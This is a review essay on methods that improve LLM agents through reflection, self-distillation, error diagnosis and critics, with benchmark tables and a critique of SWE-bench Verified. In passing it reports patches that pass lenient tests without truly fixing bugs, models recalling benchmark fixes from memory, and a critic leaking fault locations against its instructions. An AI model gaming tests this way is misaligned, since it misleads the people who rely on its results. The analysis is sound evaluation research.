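*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write reflections that lead to successful retries. A program checks the model's first answer. If the answer is wrong, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong and tries again with this reflection in its context. The reflection earns a reward if the second answer is right. GRPO then trains the model only on the reflection's tokens, because the advantage of all other tokens is set to zero.

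Suppose the model writes four reflections on the same failed attempt at the bug, and the retries after two of them succeed. The tokens of those two reflections get +1, and the tokens of the other two get −1. The successful patches get nothing, because Bensal and colleagues wanted the model to become better at reflecting in general instead of specializing in one task.

They tested this on function calling, where the model must choose the right function and fill in every parameter exactly, and on Countdown, where it must combine three or four numbers into an equation with a given result. The models trained only on questions they had failed at least once.

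| Model and task | Untrained, first try | Untrained, second try | Trained, first try | Trained, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, function calling | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, function calling | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calling | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

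The paper's headline gains of 18.1% for function calling and 34.7% for equations are percentage-point increases in the two 1.5-billion-parameter models' second-try scores after training. With two tries, the trained 7-billion-parameter model narrowly beat an untrained model ten times its size on function calling (77.3% against 76.6%).

The models became better at using their second try. The larger Qwen2 model fixed 9% of its wrong function calls before training and 18% afterwards, although Llama only went from 17% to 20%. But most of the headline gain appeared on the first try, which training never rewarded. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice in reflecting improves reasoning generally. A simpler possibility in Countdown is that a reflection can work out the correct equation, so that rewarding it is almost the same as rewarding the answer. However, they found that trained models wrote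 shorter and more general reflections, which counts against this explanation. The study compares the trained models only with untrained ones, so it doesn't show whether rewarding reflections works better than ordinary GRPO on the answers.

### Copying the improved retry

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, reward the reflection too, but they also train the agent on what the reflection made possible. Their method, ERL, works as follows:

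1. The agent attempts a task *x*. The environment returns a reward and text feedback, such as a message that the agent fell into a hole.
2. If the reward is below the maximum, the agent writes a reflection Δ. It sees the task, the failed attempt, the feedback and a memory of reflections that helped on other tasks.
3. The agent tries again with the reflection in its prompt, which produces a second attempt $y^{(2)}$ with reward $r^{(2)}$. The reflection receives the same reward, and the program stores it in the memory if the retry did well enough.
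4. GRPO updates the agent on the first attempt, the reflection and the retry.
5. The agent learns to imitate the retry from the task alone, provided the retry earned a reward.

The last step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\bigl(r^{(2)} > 0\bigr)\,\log \pi_\theta\bigl(y^{(2)} \mid x\bigr)\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a rewarded retry and 0 otherwise. The agent wrote $y^{(2)}$ with Δ in its prompt, but the loss leaves Δ out. After training, the agent therefore needs neither a reflection nor a second attempt.

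Shi and colleagues compared ERL with GRPO on two grid games, FrozenLake and Sokoban, and on HotpotQA questions with a search tool. They hid the rules of the games and replaced the usual symbols with letters, so the agent had to discover what each letter meant. It had eight moves, and each Sokoban puzzle had one box. To keep the compute roughly equal, GRPO sampled ten attempts per task, while ERL sampled four attempts and up to four retries. The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, the agent retried with the full record of its first attempt and a general request to do better, but no reflection.

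| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The paper reports gains of "up to" 81% on Sokoban and 11% on HotpotQA. These are percentage-point differences in reward (0.06 versus 0.87 and 0.45 versus 0.56), not relative improvements. The Sokoban baseline hardly learned. If an agent has a 6% chance of solving each puzzle, all ten attempts in a group fail 54% of the time, which gives GRPO no training signal from that group. The same method gained only 16 points with Olmo.

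Of the 81 points, 53 also appeared without a written reflection, so the second attempt and the copying account for much of the gain. Still, the reflection beat the raw record in all six comparisons, and on FrozenLake with Qwen, the version without reflection did much worse than GRPO. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on bug repair, a written lesson had no advantage over the raw record. The results may differ because ERL trains the agent to write useful reflections, whereas the models in the repair study had no such training.

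### Using reflection to collect better examples

Reflection can help one agent produce training data for another. In *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 attempted tasks on live websites, and a language model wrote a reflection summarizing what went wrong and how to recover. GPT-5.1 saw this reflection alongside every page in the next round. Collection for a task ended after two successes or five rounds. Liu and colleagues then deleted the reflections and trained a smaller agent to imitate the successful attempts.

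Of more than 1,500 tasks that failed in the first round, 33.6% had two successes by round five when retried with reflection, compared with 20.9% when retried without it. Retrying alone would therefore have supplied a good part of the extra data. Reflection also shortened the collected attempts from an average of 16.2 steps to 13.7.

Training on the attempts collected with reflection mainly helped the smaller agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, finish tasks in fewer steps. It used 13% to 20% fewer steps on the tasks it solved. Its success rate was 5.3 percentage points higher on WebTailBench, a set of complex web tasks, but about a point lower on the two other benchmarks.

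In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) use reflection to teach agents to recover from unreliable tools. They built 557 simulated tool environments and injected failures modelled on 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted the tasks, and a model then compared the successes with the failures and wrote 1,170 short recovery rules. To produce a training example, the program restores the environment to just before an agent's first mistake, shows the agent the matching rule and lets it continue. If the continuation succeeds, the agent learns to imitate it without seeing the rule. Other examples restart the task or turn the rule into a correction from a simulated user. The correction stays in the training prompt because a real user could send one.

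The agent is then trained with reinforcement learning, partly with broken tools. This stage also compares the agent's predictions with and without the rule, token by token. The trained 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks and 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, ahead of the other reflection methods that Dong and colleagues tested. Those scores reflect the combined effect of the new environments, the imitation and the reinforcement learning, so they can't be credited to reflection alone.

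### A target for every token

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) is also based on comparing predictions with and without extra information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a model can often identify its mistake once the error message is in its prompt. The program records how the model's predictions for its failed attempt change when the feedback is added to the prompt. The model doesn't have to write a reflection or try again.

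Take one position in the failed attempt. Let *p*(*v*) be the probability that the model originally gave to token *v*, and *q*(*v*) the probability it gives when it has the feedback. The text of the attempt up to that point is the same in both cases. The loss measures how far *p* is from *q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Training adjusts *p* and treats *q* as fixed. The gradient is

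$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\;\nabla\log p(v)$$

A second term, $\sum_v p(v)\nabla\log p(v)$, drops out because it equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always 1. Training moves against the gradient, which reverses the sign of the logarithm. The update therefore has the same form as other reinforcement learning updates, with the advantage

$$A(v) = \log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

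A token gets a positive advantage if the feedback makes it more likely and a negative one if the feedback makes it less likely.

Suppose the agent is about to write a new value for the default setting in the software library. It wrote "False", and the tests failed with a message that another module needs the setting switched on. The invented probabilities could be:

| Next token | Without feedback, *p* | With feedback, *q* | Advantage |
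|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| True | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.92 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

GRPO would give an advantage of −1 to every token of the failed attempt, including "False". SDPO penalizes "False" and strengthens "True", even though the agent never wrote "True". The advantage is zero where the error message doesn't change the predictions, which is probably the case for the search that found the right file. The extra computation is one scoring pass over existing text.

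On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The public tests that supplied feedback were a random half of the private tests that decided the score, so these figures probably measure learning on known problems more than transfer to new ones. On science questions and tool calls with separate test sets, SDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller (70.2% against 66.6%). The environment gave no text feedback on these tasks, so SDPO showed the model a successful attempt from the same group instead.

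Judging tokens separately accounts for only part of the benefit. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages into one number per answer, the method still beat GRPO, which means that the error messages carried useful information. They also had the model answer with the feedback in view, then trained it to imitate its successful answers without the feedback. This reached 42.7%, well short of SDPO, and required twice as many generated answers.

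SDPO can also learn when every attempt fails. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a model that kept past feedback in its prompt. For most of the hard problems tested, the model's success rate was initially zero even with feedback, so small corrections to its predictions must have accumulated over many updates.

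The method needs a model that understands its feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. The method also needs a stable source of predictions. When the model that read the feedback changed freely with the one being trained, accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen copy and 50.6% for one kept close to the original. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on single answers, not on agents that take many steps. Zhao and colleagues trained a film-editing agent in a similar way, using suggested actions, and it became much worse.

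### Penalizing the steps that a diagnosis names

A written diagnosis can also supply scores for individual steps. *My FAULT* (October 2026) has the agent read its own finished attempt and list its errors. Each entry gives the type of error, the step where it occurred, and an exact quote from that step. A program discards any entry whose quote does not appear in the step.

The agent first learns this format from GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses of earlier attempts. The program then estimates how much each type of error matters by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Types that are linked to failure get a price $w_k$ between 0 and 1. The total penalty for an attempt is

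$$P = \lambda \sum_k w_k\,\frac{n_k}{T}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of errors of type *k*, *T* is the number of steps and λ sets the strength. The program divides this total among the steps named in the diagnosis, in proportion to their prices.

Suppose a ten-step attempt at the bug contains one harmful edit with a penalty weight of 1 and one pointless repetition with a weight of 0.25. Each weight is divided by the ten steps, so with λ = 0.8 the total penalty is 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.025) = 0.10, with 0.08 assigned to the edit and 0.02 to the repetition. A cap keeps the penalties in successful attempts smaller than the reward for success. Reinforcement learning doesn't update the diagnoses, so the agent cannot directly learn to hide its errors.

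The table compares three methods that start from the same 4-billion-parameter agent, which had already learned to write diagnoses. The WebShop figures are average task scores, and the others are percentages of correct results.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6 | 82.2 | 45.7 |
| GiGPO | 80.6 | 83.5 | 46.5 |
| Diagnosed errors | 91.0 | 88.5 | 43.8 |

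Diagnosis helped on the longer tasks and hurt on search questions, where attempts have at most four steps and the outcome always comes soon after the mistake. The WebShop comparison is less fair because only this method trained on the graded score. One advantage in ALFWorld was that attempts with the same outcome usually contained different errors, so 95% of the groups of attempts provided a usable training signal, compared with 41% for GRPO.

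The penalties were also closer to the mistakes. Another language model marked the decisive error in 300 failed attempts. The most heavily penalized step was the marked one in 82 of them, compared with 21 for GiGPO.

Learning to write diagnoses had a large effect even before penalties were added. GRPO reached 49.3% on ALFWorld when it started from the original model and 71.6% when it started from the model trained to write diagnoses. That training used only GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses as targets and did not teach the agent which actions to take.

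### Training on explanations alone

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether an agent can improve by learning only to explain its own attempts. In its method, ROFT, a coding agent attempts a task, then writes four short reflections on a condensed record of the attempt. Each reflection names an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson applies. The agent is then trained to predict the text of these reflections, with no loss on action tokens. The method needs no retry, reward or teacher. Later attempts don't see the reflections, so any benefit must come from the updated weights.

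Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 coding tasks and adapted several other methods to the same setting. The table shows how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified each agent fixed.

| Training | Fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
| ERL | 45.6% |
| Imitating critiques by GPT-6 Luna | 46.0% |
| Imitating successful self-corrections | 46.8% |
| Imitating its own attempts, good and bad | 47.0% |
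| GRPO, 40 updates | 48.0% |
| ROFT, 20 updates | 49.2% |

ROFT's lead over GRPO is only six issues, too few to show that ROFT is better. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the paper reports two scores for ROFT, 26.8% and 29.0%, against 25.3% for GRPO. The saving in training time is clearer. ROFT reached 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%.

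When the agent was trained to imitate its own unselected attempts, without any reflection, it achieved more than half of ROFT's five-point gain. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with the explanations. But the explanations do seem to have affected particular actions. After ten updates, ROFT had raised the probability of 32% of the steps in old attempts that GPT-6 Astra labelled correct, and 21% of those it labelled wrong. For GRPO, the shares were about equal (44% and 45%).

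ROFT doesn't need successful attempts, so it can train on tasks that the agent always fails. Light and colleagues chose two tasks on which all 64 attempts had failed and trained on each separately. The success rates reached 1.75% and 3.29%. This is weak evidence of learning, since an agent with those success rates from the start would have had a 32% chance of failing all 64 attempts on the first task and a 12% chance on the second. A third task gives better evidence, since its success rate rose from 2 of 64 attempts (about 3%) to about 12%.

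### Wrong diagnoses and lucky retries

A retry can succeed even when the reflection was wrong. Suppose a plain retry fixes the bug 30% of the time, a wrong diagnosis leaves this rate unchanged, and a correct one raises it to 60%. If half the reflections are correct, the average success rate is 45%. GRPO compares each reflection's reward with this average, so wrong reflections score 15 points below it on average and correct ones 15 points above. Some wrong reflections still get rewarded, but over many attempts training favours the correct ones.

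Copying successful retries has no such correction. In this example, one in three successful retries follows a wrong diagnosis, and the agent copies those along with the rest. Copying a retry that followed a wrong diagnosis is often harmless, because the patch works and the agent never learns to reproduce the reflection. It does harm when the tests miss a fault, as with the partial fixes that Sahoo and colleagues found among passing attempts.

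A correct reflection can also cause problems if it applies only to one task. In the ALFWorld example from Reflexion, the agent went straight to desk 1 because its reflection recorded that the lamp was there. If a developer deletes the reflection and trains on this retry, the agent learns to go to desk 1 without any reason to expect a lamp there. When Shi and colleagues had the agent reflect on successful attempts as well as failures, it wrote shortcuts that solved only the current puzzle, so ERL reflects only after failures. Light and colleagues suspect that ERL scored low in their comparison because it trains on retries with the reflection removed.

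ERL's memory can keep a bad lesson in use for longer. On Sokoban, the Olmo agent scored slightly higher without the memory (0.24) than with it (0.20). Shi and colleagues suggest that inaccurate early reflections had made later ones worse, but the difference could also be chance, since the test used only 100 puzzles.

SDPO trains on corrections without first checking whether they work, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback can prevent learning. Adding GRPO's outcome-based advantage as a second training signal helped their smallest Qwen3 model, whose corrections were least reliable, but slightly hurt larger ones.

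The quote check in *My FAULT* catches invented evidence but not wrong conclusions, since an agent can quote a harmless step correctly and still blame it for the failure. Before reinforcement learning, the agent placed the main error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's choice in only 48% of held-out attempts. The method worked on ALFWorld anyway, perhaps because the penalties are small and fade to zero by the end of training. A version with constant penalties reached 79.1%, compared with 91.0% with fading penalties, though the two runs also differed in other ways.

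ROFT gives a wrong explanation as much weight as a correct one. Telling the agent whether its attempt had passed the final tests made no difference to the result, probably because the record already included the output of tests the agent had run itself. The content of the explanations does seem to matter. When Light and colleagues doubled the weight of passages that cited evidence or proposed a correction, the agent solved about 54% of 64 training tasks after one update, compared with 50.6% when all passages counted equally.

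## What does a critic add while an agent is working?

A reflection written after a failed attempt can help only the next attempt, but a critic can act sooner. A program can use a critic to choose among candidate actions at each step, to comment every few steps, or to choose among finished attempts. For the software bug, the critic might rank the proposed edit to the default setting last, point out after ten steps that the agent keeps rereading one file, or pick the best of sixteen patches.

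### Choosing the next action

Choosing the best of 16 candidate actions at every step improved Choudhury's household agent. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, apply the same idea to coding agents and compare its cost with that of extra attempts. Let $c_\pi$ be the cost of proposing an action, $c_g$ the cost of scoring it and $c_{\text{env}}$ the cost of running it. For *N* complete attempts of *T* steps, each with a final score that costs $c_v$, the total is

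$$C_{\text{parallel}} \approx N T (c_\pi + c_{\text{env}}) + N c_v$$

If the agent instead proposes *K* actions at each step and runs only the best *B* of them, the total is

$$C_{\text{guide}} \approx T (K c_\pi + K c_g + B c_{\text{env}})$$

Suppose an attempt takes 40 steps, and each action costs 1 unit to propose, 0.5 to score and 3 to run. Eight complete attempts cost 1,280 units plus the final scoring. A single attempt in which the agent proposes and scores eight candidates per step, then runs one, costs 600. If running actions were free, the eight attempts would cost 320 and the single attempt 480. Scoring candidates at each step therefore saves money only where the environment is expensive to use.

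When the agent runs only one action per step, the critic has to judge that action before seeing its result. A search over future states avoids this by running several actions, comparing the results and continuing from the best. With four candidates per step, looking three steps ahead means visiting 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 states, and the program has to restore an earlier state before trying each alternative. If the actions can't be undone, the program must rank them without running them or use another model to predict their results, and errors in those predictions build up with every step. Running several complete attempts causes a similar problem on live systems, since eight attempts at booking a flight could buy eight tickets. A comment from the critic doesn't require a copy of the environment, but it can't change a step the agent has already taken.

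### Training a small critic to comment

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents, whose weights stayed fixed. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the attempt so far and its own earlier comments. It checks for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and adds a sentence or two of guidance. It is instructed not to give commands or code and, after step 100 of 150, to recommend submitting any patch that addresses the issue.

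Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 comments on attempts at 500 issues, and the small critic learns to imitate the comments. Comments on failed attempts stay in the data.
2. The small critic writes ten comments at each review point, and Opus picks the best and the worst by how correct and how clear their guidance is. Direct preference optimization then trains the critic on these pairs.

The second stage addresses a weakness that remained after the first. Another language model judged 67% of Opus's comments both correct and specific, but only 29% of the small critic's. A further 53% of the small critic's comments pointed in the right direction but were too vague. With *z* for the attempt so far, $f_c$ for the better comment and $f_r$ for the worse one, the second stage maximizes

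$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_c \mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_c \mid z)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_r \mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_r \mid z)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the critic after the first stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a scaling constant. Only the 4-billion-parameter critic went through this stage.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that six agents solved.

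| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | 4B, imitation | 4B, both stages | 8B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

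The paper's headline gains of 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points use whichever trained critic did better for each agent. Averaged over the six agents, the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic adds 1.9 points. Training it by imitation raises the gain to 7.8 points, and using both training stages raises it to 10.2. About four fifths of that 10.2-point gain comes from training, and the rest comes from adding the untrained critic.

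The results behind that average vary widely between models. The untrained critic made GPT-OSS-120B worse but gave GLM-4.7-Flash more than half of its total gain. Without a critic, GLM submitted a patch in only 36% of its attempts, compared with 70% with the untrained critic. A reminder to submit might have produced much of this improvement, but Gandhi and colleagues did not test one. Reminders can't explain the results for o3-mini, which submitted a patch 99% of the time without a critic and still gained 9.2 points from the critic trained in both stages.

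The 500 training issues came from the same repositories as the test issues, although no issue appeared in both sets, so the critic may have learned facts about these projects as well as general advice. On 300 issues in other programming languages, the 8-billion-parameter critic raised two agents' success rates by 2.0 percentage points each, or six issues, compared with 5.0 and 5.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The issues in other languages were also harder for the agents, so unfamiliar repositories may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

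### Commenting only when there is a problem

A critic that reviews only at fixed intervals can let an agent repeat a failing command several times, and an unnecessary comment can disrupt good work. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a critic that reviews the attempt every five steps, or every ten on the longest tasks. It also reviews when the agent repeats itself, fails three commands in a row, takes six actions without a successful edit or tries to finish. Most reviews end without a comment.

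If the critic finds a problem, it writes a note about that problem alone, saying where it is, what should change and how to check the result. The same model then audits the note in a separate call and rejects it if the evidence is weak or the correction unnecessary. An accepted note stays in the agent's prompt until another audit finds visible evidence that the agent has met the note's criterion for success. The critic may revise the advice in the meantime, but not the criterion. The fixed criterion matters because an agent can follow the advice and still leave the fault in place.

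In one attempt, an agent searched a repository eight times and found nothing. Its search tool did not support an option it was using, and the agent had hidden the error messages. The critic's note explained this and supplied a working command, which the agent ran unchanged. The agent found the right file and eventually solved the task, which it had failed in all three attempts without a critic.

Mei and colleagues compared Opera with four other critics, using Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic:

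- SWE-PRM, a 2025 method with the same lead author as *Steer, Don't Solve*, checks recent steps against the list of twelve errors that the later paper reused.
- SWE-Search scores the agent's last action and explains the score.
- LLM-as-a-Verifier gives the agent's solution a score from 1 to 20.
- Agentic Rubrics, from Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, checks a patch against a list of criteria.

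The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation over three runs. DeepSWE consists of long, newly written engineering tasks.

| Critic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro, 100 tasks | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 ± 1.7 | 75.3 ± 1.2 | 32.4 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 77.7 ± 2.5 | 36.6 ± 3.1 |
| SWE-Search | 70.0 ± 4.7 | 77.3 ± 3.8 | 38.6 ± 4.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 71.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 2.3 | 38.9 ± 2.3 |
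| Agentic Rubrics | 71.9 ± 4.5 | 78.3 ± 3.2 | 39.5 ± 2.8 |
| Opera | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 79.3 ± 3.5 | 41.3 ± 3.1 |

Every critic helped on average, but Opera beat the best of the others by only 0.6 to 1.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. It beat SWE-PRM by more on two of the three benchmarks. Without the audits, Opera scored 68.5%, 78.3% and 36.9%, almost the same as SWE-PRM, so rejecting bad comments probably accounts for most of its lead over SWE-PRM.

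The competing methods were also modified for this comparison. SWE-PRM normally reviews only at fixed intervals, but here it followed Opera's schedule. SWE-Search ran without the tree search that its scores were meant to guide. The last two methods normally rank finished patches, but here they advised an agent that was about to finish.

A critic's comments can also do harm. Mei and colleagues found that stronger agents more often solved tasks they had never solved without the critic, but also more often failed tasks they had always solved without it. The small Qwen3.5-9B solved no DeepSWE task with or without comments.

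An agent can keep the benefit of a critic after the critic is removed. Mei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts under Opera's guidance, with the critic's diagnoses rewritten as the agent's reasoning. Without the critic, its score on repositories outside the training data rose from 28.7% to 38.9%. Training on a stronger model's attempts worked about as well there (39.5%) but lowered its Terminal-Bench score from 23.6% to 7.9%, while training on the guided attempts left that score about the same.

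### Does the critic judge the work or supply the answer?

A strong critic could raise an agent's score simply by telling it the solution. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by using Opus itself as the critic, with two prompts. SWE-PRM's original prompt asks for specific instructions, and the other allowed only general guidance.

| Agent | No critic | General comments | Specific comments |
|---|---|---|---|
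| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 26.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 38.2% | 48.0% |

In a sample of 50 issues, agents copied an average of 32% of the lines in their final patches from the specific comments, compared with 1% from the general ones. Much of the additional gain from specific comments therefore probably comes from Opus writing the fix. But when Opus suggested several possible fixes in one comment, the agent sometimes implemented the wrong one.

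General comments still added 18 points with almost no copied code, but they can give away part of a solution in ways that counting copied lines doesn't detect. In one example, the small trained critic gave the file and line number of the fault, although it was instructed not to tell the agent where to look.

Opera provides a better test because Mei and colleagues also let agents criticize themselves, which adds no outside knowledge. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.2 points this way, about 70% of its gain with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. Much of the benefit for a capable agent therefore seems to come from stopping to review its work, although some may come from the extra computation. The weaker Qwen3.5-9B apparently needed the stronger model's knowledge, because on the two benchmarks where it solved any tasks, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6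 Sol's.

### Choosing among finished attempts

A critic that waits until the end can examine the finished patch. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read a whole attempt and answer YES if it solved the issue and NO if it did not. The score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

The training labels come from running tests, but the finished critic runs none.

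Raghavendra and colleagues do not train a critic for their main method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes about 20 criteria for the issue at hand, each with a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks each criterion as met ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$) for every patch, again without running tests. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

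For the software bug, the criteria could be that the patch corrects the parser (weight 3), leaves the default setting unchanged (3), handles empty input (2) and makes no unrelated edits (1). A patch that changes the default but meets the other three criteria would score 6/9, or 0.67. Exploring the repository lets the model name particular classes and functions. Without this step, the share of issues solved fell by 4.0 points for one agent and 1.4 for the other.

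| Critic | Agent | Attempts | Average single attempt | Selected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| SWE-RM | Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% |

These results do not show which critic is better, because the studies used different agent software and numbers of attempts. In a closer comparison within the rubric study, Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to write rubrics and another to answer YES or NO about patches. The rubrics selected better patches, but the YES-or-NO critic had only 4,696 training examples. Shum and colleagues, who used up to 100,000 examples, found that with fewer than about 5,000, selection could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain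 a wrong attempt with a mistakenly high score.

The critic's context limit also affects how well it works. Only 12.5% of attempts fit into a version of SWE-RM limited to 32,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 256,000 increased the share of issues solved by the selected attempts from 67.4% to 74.4%.

A critic can be good at selecting among an agent's attempts and still score them unreliably. Two early versions of SWE-RM improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but the first had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.08, while the second had an AUROC of 0.67 and a calibration error of 0.21. When Shum and colleagues used each version as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with the first, but training collapsed with the second.

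### Comments or more attempts?

A small trained critic can reduce the total cost of running an agent. Qwen3-Next-80B cost $0.08 per issue on its own and $0.03 with the 8-billion-parameter critic, including the cost of the critic, because it finished in fewer steps. By contrast, general comments from Opus raised the cost of a Qwen3-32B attempt from $0.05 to $0.27, enough for about five attempts without a critic.

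It is unclear whether those five attempts would do better, since neither Gandhi and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues compared their critics with extra attempts at equal cost. Qwen3-32B happened to reach 40.6% both with specific comments from Opus and with rubrics choosing among sixteen attempts. The attempt with comments cost $0.34 in total, while writing the rubric and grading sixteen patches cost $0.29, not counting the attempts themselves. This favours comments, but the agent software differed, and the comments supplied much of the code.

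Extra attempts also have a limit. Sixteen attempts by Qwen3-Coder-30B included a success for only 65.6% of issues. That figure would be close to 100% if every attempt had an independent 39.6% chance on every issue. Selecting among patches can't help with the remaining third, because every patch is wrong. A critic's comment during an attempt might help, since it can change what the agent tries.

### Why OpenAI no longer trusts SWE-bench Verified

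Most of these coding results depend on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it. One is that some of its problems are flawed. In February, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of those audited, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

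The other reason is that models have seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that were audited. Even if every problem outside the audit is sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the research group's own tests, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier error estimate of 5% to 10%.

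Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches that had passed and would not have merged many of them. Raghavendra and colleagues found a patch that stopped a crash in a plotting library by returning an empty bounding box, which passed the tests but scored low on the rubric. When rubrics rejected patches that had passed, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria to be useful objections and the rest unhelpful, for example because they demanded one particular fix. Best-of-N results on this benchmark count all such rejections against the critic.

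OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. It then withdrew the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Mei and colleagues used OpenAI's audit to correct their 100 tasks.

Comparing the same agent with and without a critic controls for some of these problems, because broken tests and fixes the agent has memorized affect both results. It doesn't control for fixes the critic has memorized. Opus 4.5 could reproduce part of an official fix, so Opus 4.6 may have memorized some of the fixes it suggested to Gandhi and colleagues' agents. Memorization is a less likely explanation for Opera's 8.9-point gain on DeepSWE, whose tasks do not come from existing bug reports.

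## When can a confidence estimate stop an agent early?

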